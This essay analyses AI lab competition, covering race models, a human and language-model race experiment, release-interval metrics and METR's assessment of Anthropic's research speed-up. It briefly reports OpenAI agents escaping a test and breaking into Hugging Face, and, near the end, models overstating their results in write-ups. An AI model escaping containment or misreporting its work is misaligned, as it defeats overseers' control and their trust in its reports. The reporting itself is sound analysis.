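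Qi (2026), in the preliminary draft *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that a mandatory waiting period meant to prevent rushing could backfire if labs have to freeze their models while they wait. Suppose competition would lead two labs to release after ten months of development. If the law adds a two-month review, they freeze their models after eight months and still release after ten, so the public gets a less finished model on the same day. Qi's economic model leaves out the main purpose of a review, since nobody in it learns anything during the wait or blocks a release. Qi does identify a real risk, though, that labs could meet rules on testing time by submitting an earlier version.

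### How well the assumptions fit real labs

Labs watch and respond to each other, as both code reds showed, and they hide their progress. According to Axios, Anthropic and OpenAI each had internal models in November 2026 that were far more powerful than anything they sold. The deployment lag is therefore one of the more realistic parts of Fudenberg and Koh's model. But they assume that an AI model is harmless until its release, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test. If unreleased models are dangerous too, secret racing is probably somewhat less tempting, because the lab takes on the risk before it earns anything.

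Fudenberg and Koh and Gan both assume that a disaster hurts every lab. That would be true of a catastrophe that destroyed the industry, but smaller failures have mostly hurt the lab responsible. OpenAI had to stop training after its agents escaped, while its rivals seem to have carried on. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. When a lab bears most of the damage itself, it has more reason to be careful, but its rivals have less reason to slow down with it.

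The assumption that safety knowledge grows at a fixed speed is doubtful, because a pause could raise or lower that speed. A lab that pauses could speed up safety work by moving staff and chips to it. But a pause that also limits safety researchers' use of the best models, as OpenAI's did in September, could slow it down. In that case, the labs would give up more growth by pacing than the formulas imply.

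Real labs also don't know where the safety threshold is, unlike the firms in these models, which know exactly how dangerous their technology is. METR, for example, could not robustly estimate what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. Two labs that agreed on the principle of pacing could therefore disagree in good faith about whether they had already passed the threshold.

A model with only two firms makes cooperation look easier than it is. With five American companies and several Chinese ones, each lab has to monitor many rivals, and a single lab that ignores the others can end the cooperation. The assumption that development costs nothing is also unrealistic, since labs spend billions. This may matter less than it seems, because a lab that has already committed to buying chips saves little by leaving them idle.

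### People in a simulated race

Economic models assume that firms work out the best strategy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead studied what people do. They paired volunteers recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

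Only players who won or tied for first place could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The last column below gives each player's expected points if both always chose unsafe development, compared with 59 points in every group if both always chose safe development.

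| Maximum risk of a setback | People analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round | Expected points if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 7 |

People chose unsafe development more than half the time, even where doing so together would lose them most of their earnings. The prize partly explains this, because a single unsafe choice is enough to win a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe. With a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries a 10% chance of a setback and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

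Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose unsafe development more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. A player's taste for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict unsafe choices.

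The findings about rivals come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not specify in advance. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. Some of this difference may reflect pairs who were reckless from the start rather than players copying each other. When Fernández Domingos and Han accounted for each pair's general tendency to choose unsafely, the odds were only 1.3 times as high for players who had just played safe, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

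The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, being further ahead slightly increased the odds of another unsafe choice.

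Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. Unlike in the economic models, a setback affected only the player who had taken the risk. A version in which one player's recklessness could wipe out both would be a closer test of Fudenberg and Koh's idea that a shared danger can restrain rivals.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment.

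| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move, which was the main influence on people's choices. People also varied much more. Pham and colleagues found 11 common patterns of play, covering 87% of all records. Human records appeared in every pattern, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Just over half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of the 11.

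A model can also choose a move without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race after a move and 17% of those about expected payoffs. They did not report the same check for the seven models in the comparison, some of which are much more capable, so it is unclear how far the problem extends.

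Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to the language models as anything from very cautious to very fond of risk. Among the models they tested this way, changing the description from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In people, measured taste for risk was almost unrelated to how they played. A simulation of lab leaders that used language models could therefore produce a reckless race or a careful one, depending on how its designer described the leaders.

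## Whether release intervals measure a lab's strength

Release dates are public and exact, so people often use them to judge which lab is ahead. They reason that a lab that builds and releases faster than its rivals will learn more in the same time, and so stay ahead. This reasoning comes from air combat and manufacturing.

### Speed in air combat and business

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, divided a fighter pilot's decisions into a loop of four steps: observe, orient (work out what new information means), decide and act. He thought that a pilot who went through this loop faster than an opponent could dominate the fight. The blogger Beren explains that the advantage can compound because the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. Its actions then go wrong, and each mistake leaves it further behind.

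George Stalk, a consultant at BCG, made a similar argument about companies in his 1988 article *Time—The Next Source of Competitive Advantage*, which called time a strategic weapon and "the equivalent of money". According to BCG, he had studied Japanese companies that did well without being the largest in their industries. One of his examples was Honda, which introduced or replaced 113 motorcycle models in 18 months during a fight with Yamaha, while Yamaha managed only 37. Comparing the two companies this way is close to judging a lab by how many models it launches.

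Speed is of little use without good judgement. "Doing stupid things faster is not necessarily any better," Beren writes. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) adds that a decision can also come too early, since it may be better to wait until the opponent is weakest. Suppose one lab completes 12 cycles a year and improves its model by 2% each time, while another completes 4 and improves its by 8%. After a year, the faster lab's model is 27% better and the slower lab's is 36% better.

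Beren thinks the compounding advantage appears only in contests between a few players who understand the game and whose actions are quick, reversible and powerful. Building a factory doesn't meet these conditions, because competitors can plan a response long before it opens. A large pretraining run also takes months, though it is easier to hide. Boyd's loop applies better to prices and product features, which a lab can change within days.

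The release interval also differs from the time it takes to develop a model. If a lab takes six months to develop each model and starts a new one every month, it will release a model every month. In a steady pipeline, the average release interval equals the development time divided by the number of models in progress. A lab could therefore halve its interval by working on twice as many models at once, without learning any faster from each one.

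### Four counts of the same industry

The investment firm ARK put the industry's median release interval at 37.5 days for 2023 and 11 days for early 2026. Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026) covers 67 releases by seven labs and gives a similar interval for 2023. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, covers 223 language models from ten labs. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026), by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, gives a rate of about two releases every three days, based on the catalogue of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

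| Days between releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARK, median | 37.5 | – | – | 11 |
| Segreto, average | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Keenable, average | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Tunguz, average | – | – | – | 1.5 |

The 2026 figures cover only part of the year. Tunguz's count begins in November 2025 and shows no rise in the release rate. This is consistent with the longer trend, because most of the increase came before then. Even in Keenable's count, the rate in the first seven months of 2026 was only about 12% higher than in 2025.

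Pooling the labs makes the release interval look much shorter than any one lab's. If seven labs each release a model every eight weeks, with launches evenly spaced, the industry releases one every eight days. Segreto found average intervals in 2026 of 29 days for Anthropic and 35 for OpenAI, compared with 8 for the whole group. Segreto attributes much of the industry's acceleration to this effect, but pooling explains why the interval is short better than why it has fallen recently. Between 2024 and 2026, the pooled interval shrank by a factor of 3.6, OpenAI's by 2.9 and Anthropic's by 4.

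Counting smaller models also shortens the average interval. Segreto describes the count as covering flagship models, but the 55-day average for Anthropic in 2025 matches the release dates only if it includes all six Claude launches, one of which was Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

Public release dates can also be a poor guide to when a lab reached a given level. OpenAI's o3 came out 132 days after o1, but OpenAI had announced it only 15 days after releasing o1. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 63 days before it released a model of that class to the public. A staged launch also gives a model more than one possible release date. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June and promised wider access later.

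### How often the lead changes

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Both figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score.

Epoch counted 17 leading models, but some replaced a model from the same lab. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company held the lead for 194 days. It led again for 216 days in 2025, with four models in succession, until Google released Gemini 3.

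Epoch also counts any increase in the score, however small. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by 150.5 to 150.0, though the uncertainty range for each score spans at least nine points. Tunguz counted only gains of at least three points on Artificial Analysis's index and found a median of about 3.5 months between them.

A similar threshold brings Epoch's figures close to Tunguz's. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the median time between leading models on Epoch's index was about 46 days. If a new leader counts only when it beats the last one counted by at least three points, only Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro qualify after GPT-5, and the median rises to 103 days, or about 3.4 months. A three-point gain is not equivalent on the two indexes, so the close match is partly luck, but the threshold clearly has a large effect on the median.

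Which lab leads Epoch's index can depend on when someone checks it. ProPakistani (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, giving Anthropic its first lead since June 2024. But GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points in the table Epoch published with its count of leaders. Epoch recalculates past scores as it adds models and benchmarks, so small leads can appear or disappear.

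### Anthropic's releases counted three ways

Anthropic launched 18 models for general use between February 2025 and 9 November 2026. The dates below come from its *Release notes* and *Claude Platform release notes*, and from Epoch for the two earliest models. A flagship is a model from the top of Anthropic's public range at the time. The list leaves out Mythos models, which only approved customers could use.

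| Release date | Model | Days since last release | Days since last flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | 3.7 Sonnet (flagship) | – | – |
| 22 May 2025 | Opus 4 (flagship) | 87 | 87 |
| 5 August 2025 | Opus 4.1 (flagship) | 75 | 75 |
| 29 September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | – |
| 15 October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | 16 | – |
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 (flagship) | 40 | 111 |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 (flagship) | 73 | 73 |
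| 17 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | – |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 (flagship) | 58 | 70 |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 (flagship) | 42 | 42 |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 (flagship) | 12 | 12 |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 21 | – |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | 24 | – |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 (flagship) | 39 | 84 |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21 | – |
| 28 September 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | – |
| 7 October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | 9 | – |
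| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 (flagship) | 33 | 69 |

Over the whole period, the median interval is 33 days for all releases and 73 for flagships. The median for all releases fell 59%, from 55 days for intervals that ended in 2025 to 22.5 for those that ended in 2026. The flagship median fell only 20%, from 87 days to 69.5, and the 2025 figure is based on three intervals. Much of the apparent acceleration came from a wider range of products, since Anthropic added the Fable line above Opus and kept updating the smaller models. Counting only new generations would leave a single interval of 383 days, from Opus 4 to Fable 5.

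Anthropic may have no interval between models that took the lead. Up to June 2026, where Epoch's analysis ends, two of its models came close in this period, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. Opus 4.6 beat every earlier model, but OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day and it scored 0.3 points higher. If both Anthropic models count as leaders, the interval is 124 days, and if neither does, there is none. OpenAI took the lead with eight models between April 2025 and April 2026, at a median interval of 56 days. Anthropic was therefore releasing models at shorter and shorter intervals during a period when OpenAI usually had the best one. By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had the top score, 174, according to Globaia.

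### Whether labs that release more often do better

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, argued that if AI could help improve itself even a little, new models and products should come out more often. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the claim by counting major releases over four quarters. The count supported him, as Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled since 2023 and OpenAI's had more than doubled, while Google's had stayed flat until a burst of releases that spring.

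More releases do not necessarily mean more progress, so the table compares SwiftAlerts' release counts with the rise in each lab's best Epoch score over roughly the same year.

| Lab | Releases, year to June 2026 | Best score, June 2025 | Best score, June 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 143.1 | 161.0 | 17.9 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 147.1 | 161.3 | 14.2 |
| Google | 4 | 146.2 | 155.1 | 8.9 |
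| DeepSeek | 2 | 142.0 | 149.7 | 7.7 |
| Meta | 0 | 133.0 | 154.6 | 21.5 |

Without Meta, the rank correlation between number of releases and size of gains is 1, meaning that the other four labs fall in the same order on both. Including Meta lowers the correlation to zero. Five labs are too few to settle the question, and the result depends heavily on one of them.

Meta went a year without a major release between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark in April 2026. Llama 4 had scored 14 points below o3, which OpenAI released days later, but Muse Spark came within about 3 points of the leader. Part of the gain may have been easy, because a lab that is behind can copy methods that others have already shown to work. Still, anyone who judged Meta by its release interval in March 2026 would have badly underestimated its next model. SwiftAlerts and Segreto both wrote in the summer of 2026 that Meta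 had not released a frontier language model since Llama 4, without counting Muse Spark, and Segreto cited the gap as an example of falling behind.

Meta even ranks among the fastest labs under a looser definition of a release. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* puts its overall rate at 3.0 releases a month, compared with 2.4 for OpenAI and 2.1 for Anthropic.

Even where more frequent releases coincide with faster progress, they may not cause it. A lab with more money can hire more staff, buy more chips and develop several models at once, which would shorten its release interval and improve its models. SwiftAlerts acknowledged that funding, management or a decision to release more often could explain the pattern as well as AI that improves AI.

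Mollick's contrast with other labs has also weakened since June. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google was still speeding up its releases, but that its latest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was only slightly more capable than the one before. OpenAI's releases show how little the interval can reveal about work inside a lab. On 3 September, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that the company had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol 26 days later, at a time when it had stopped training its most capable models.

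The leading labs differ even less in user ratings, so release intervals can explain little there. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists scores from LM Arena, the leaderboard that OpenAI tried to top during its code red. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that users would prefer its answer about 53% of the time. xAI came second, although Mollick had not counted it among the labs that were speeding up.

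The number of models a lab releases does not track its revenue growth any better. Anthropic launched four models for general use in each of the second and third quarters of 2026, but its quarterly revenue rose by about $6.9 billion in the second and about $5.4 billion in the third. Two quarters are weak evidence, especially as a shortage of chips may have limited sales.

Market share depends heavily on price. Tunguz found that models not near the frontier processed about 84% of the text handled by the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In one week of August 2026, six models handled 80% of that traffic. On average, they scored 77% as high as the best model and cost 2.5% as much as Fable 5. Big customers often buy directly from the labs, so these figures probably understate demand for the best models. But cheap models matter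 to a lab's sales, even though counting them exaggerates how fast the lab is advancing.

### Evidence from other industries

Research on other products gives some support to Stalk. A 2013 meta-analysis of earlier studies by Cankurtaran, Langerak and Griffin found that faster product development tended to go with more successful products. This is a correlation, so good teams may simply be both faster and more successful. The finding also concerns development time rather than the time between launches. For an AI lab, the closest equivalent is the time from starting a model to releasing it, which outsiders seldom know.

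Software companies have a more direct way to check whether speed causes harm. DORA, a Google research programme on how teams build and run software, is known for four measures:

- how often a team puts changes into use;
- how long a change takes to get there;
- what share of changes cause a failure that needs fixing;
- how long the team takes to restore service.

A team that speeds up by skipping tests should score better on the first two measures but worse on the others. DORA has generally found that the best teams do well on all four, partly because they make small changes that are easy to test and reverse. A lab can work this way when it adjusts a filter or an app feature, but this is harder with a new model because one training run can change thousands of behaviours at once.

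### What a better measure would include

A useful measure for labs would likewise combine speed with quality. It would also track progress over time instead of counting launches, so that a lab could not score better by splitting the same progress into more releases. One method in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids this problem by spreading each gain over the days between two record-setting models. Epoch still found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. The exception was a programming test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools.

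| What to record | What it would add | How a lab could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gained per year on outsiders' tests | Progress, however the lab divides its releases | Train on tasks that resemble the tests |
| Research cycle | How fast the lab learns from experiments | Run many trivial experiments |
| Deployment lag, with dates for staff, limited and public use | How long the lab had a model before others did | Declare late that the model is usable |
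| Testing window for the final version | Whether the lab saved time on safety testing | Call a version final, then change it |
| Share of releases withdrawn or urgently repaired, and repair time | Whether speed led to failures | Define failure narrowly |

Outsiders can already estimate the capability gains and many of the failures, but they would need a lab's help to estimate most of the other measures. Of all these measures, the research cycle is the closest to Boyd's loop and the hardest to compare between labs, because one lab's experiment may be a hundred times larger than another's.

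Deciding what counts as a failure would also cause disputes. A simple rule would count Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June as a failed release with a 19-day repair, though Anthropic could object that it was obeying a government order. But if labs could leave out withdrawals they considered unfair, few failures would remain. It would be better to record every withdrawal with its reason and let readers decide which ones matter.

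Adding the parts into one score would also be a mistake. A long deployment lag may result from careful testing, a shortage of chips or a decision to keep a model for the lab's own research, and no one can tell which from a formula. With a single score, a lab could also offset more failures by releasing models faster, a trade-off that DORA's separate measures are meant to expose.

Labs would find it harder to choose convenient dates if someone else recorded them at the time. Embedded evaluators could note when staff first used a model and which version testers received, as METR did from outside in its log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Labs might resist publishing these records immediately because rivals could use them to predict the next launch. The evaluators could instead publish the dates a few months after each release, when outsiders could still use them to check a lab's claims about its speed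 but rivals could no longer plan around that launch.

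## How fast research moves inside Anthropic

A faster research cycle can help a lab more than frequent releases do, because a better model can help to build its successor. Suppose a lab takes 200 days to develop each model, until one of its models speeds up the researchers and cuts this to 180. If the gain happens only once, every later model will also take 180 days, but if each new model cuts the time by another 10%, the fifth model, counting from the 180-day one, will take about 118. The first takes 180 days in either case, so even the lab may not know at first whether the gain will repeat.

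The far end of the second path is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Experts disagree about how likely this is. *When AI Builds AI*, the record of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warned that automated AI research could be a source of "major strategic surprise". It also noted that some observers regard AI as just another software tool for researchers.

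Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's prospectus that the company expects to lose if its rivals automate research and it does not. This expectation makes sense if the gains compound, because the first lab to automate research would pull further ahead with each model. If the gain happens only once, a slower lab could catch up as soon as it had a similar model.

### The evidence Anthropic published in June

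In June 2026, Anthropic published its own figures in *When AI builds itself*. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Neither figure measures how much faster research goes. Claude's share of the code does not depend on how useful the code is or who decided to write it, and Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers a case in which engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work that every piece of code requires, such as deciding what to build. Even if coding became instant, they could only double their output, because the other work would fill their whole day. To produce eight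 times as much useful code, they would also have to do the other work at least four times faster.

Much of the extra code may instead be worth little. In a July note, METR (2026) suggested several possible reasons. AI might write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. It might write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Or researchers might be making things that don't help their research because they enjoy working this way. One of Anthropic's examples fits the second explanation. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic benefited, but it didn't save four years of work, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to the job.

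In March, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* urged the company to state precisely what it believed, or to leave such surveys out if it did not think they were informative. METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report. According to METR (2026), the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

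Tests on fixed tasks are more informative, though each has its own weakness:

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier | Later | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much Claude speeds up a small training program | about 3 times, May 2025 | about 52 times, April 2026 | Depends on how slow the original program was |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | Another copy of Claude judged success |
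| How often Claude proposed a better next step than the researcher had taken | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Covers only moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

Claude is far better than people at tasks such as speeding up a small training program. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Claude is much weaker at choosing what to do. When Anthropic compared Claude's suggestions with the researcher's choices at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time.

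Anthropic accepts that its models still lack judgement, but argues that this may not slow research much. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at that kind of work. If Anthropic is right, a lab could speed up a great deal while people still chose the direction.

### What METR saw inside the company

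From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's records to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on training runs, computing power, staffing and the test scores of unreleased models. It did not ask to use the unreleased models.

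METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. To put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones, METR dated them by the day most employees gained access.

The estimate depends a good deal on METR's method. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the spread of difficulty among the tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also made fairly slow progress just before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have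 understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

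Competition limited what the public could learn about the pace of research. Anthropic had a real reason for secrecy if knowing how it sped up would help a rival do the same. But that secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether the company's account of the danger is right. METR told readers where redactions had affected its conclusions, which helps, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

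Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, points out that Anthropic's technical reports had suggested Mythos Preview caused a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump but the unreleased ones cannot, because scores kept rising quickly after Mythos. Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up also rose, from at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5 in September to about 1.7 times with Haiku 5.5 in October. The data so far do not establish that the speed-up is compounding, because a lab that had permanently doubled its pace would have produced much the same data.

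### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried many more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

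In informal Slack polls, staff said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that even a large speedup for researchers is compatible with a much smaller speedup in progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

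Cotra treats progress as the product of computing power and better methods. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, two in total. To double the total to four while computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before. Cotra puts this multiple at 2.5 to 3 on reasonable assumptions, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 because nobody knows exactly how much of the speed-up AI has caused.

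Finding better methods also takes researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. With the same chips, a lab then needs nine times as much labour to make discoveries three times as fast, and four times as much to make them twice as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the final estimate to about ten, close to the staff's figure of 12.

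The match is less impressive than it looks. In its July note, METR guessed that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. That differs from the other estimate by a factor of nearly three, so a poll result anywhere from 3 to 12 could have seemed to confirm a doubling.

### The August report and the policy threshold

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and thought that calling this roughly two would have informed readers better.

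The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. It matters because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets its threshold at two. By Cotra's summary of the July version, a model or trend crosses it under two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- It is plausible that AI caused the speed-up, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

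Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is probably right if "about twice" is close enough, but the wording leaves room for argument. METR compared the present with an average over 19 months, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate, which may have been higher. It is also unclear whether AI has to account for the whole doubling. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level.

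Anthropic moved quickly once the question was public. In the first week of November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

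The policy covers both expected and observed progress, so the threshold applies either way, but the wording still matters for the company. If Anthropic had said it had observed the doubling, people would have asked when it began and whether the August report was wrong. But expectation is the more useful test for a warning. METR needed about a year of scores to estimate the change in pace, and a lab that waited for a clear trend would learn of the danger months late.

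METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but it objected to how Anthropic described the research speed-up from those models. METR had raised a related problem in May, when it said that in its February report, Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

### What limits a research cycle

Faster coding speeds up only the part of a research cycle that people spend coding. Suppose a cycle takes 100 hours, 40 of them coding, and AI makes coding five times faster:

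| Part of the cycle | Before | Coding is 5 times faster | Checking and choosing are too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Running experiments | 30 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Checking results | 15 hours | 15 hours | 3 hours |
| Choosing what to try next | 15 hours | 15 hours | 3 hours |
| **Total** | **100 hours** | **68 hours** | **44 hours** |

The cycle falls to 68% of its old length, so the lab can complete about 1.5 times as many cycles. Even if coding took no time, the cycle would still last 60 hours, so the lab has to save time on something other than coding to double its speed. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times faster.

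Running experiments becomes the main limit in the last column, taking 30 of the 44 hours. A large training run still occupies its chips for months, however quickly someone writes the code. AI can help by making the training program more efficient, as in Anthropic's test, but the company warns that the 52-fold gain there does not carry over to real training. Researchers who can set up more experiments also need more chips, or each experiment will be delayed longer. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a way around this limit, in which better models bring in more revenue to pay for more computing power. But Anthropic was short of chips for much of 2026 even as its revenue soared.

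Faster coding can make checking slower. Anthropic found that its engineers could not review code as quickly as Claude produced it. If checking took twice as long in the example because there was more code to read, the cycle would last 83 hours instead of 68, and the lab would lose almost half the time it had saved. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

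Deciding what to try is harder to delegate. Anthropic reports that staff now have far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. Someone has to choose among them, and testing twice as many ideas does not double progress if the extra ones are worse.

The example leaves out that a researcher can start a second experiment while the first is running, so the number of experiments can grow more than the length of each cycle suggests. With enough chips, a lab could double its output without halving the length of any cycle. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't tell which of these limits METR considered or how close Anthropic was to them.

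### What models can do alone

Models do much worse when they have to find the important idea themselves. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

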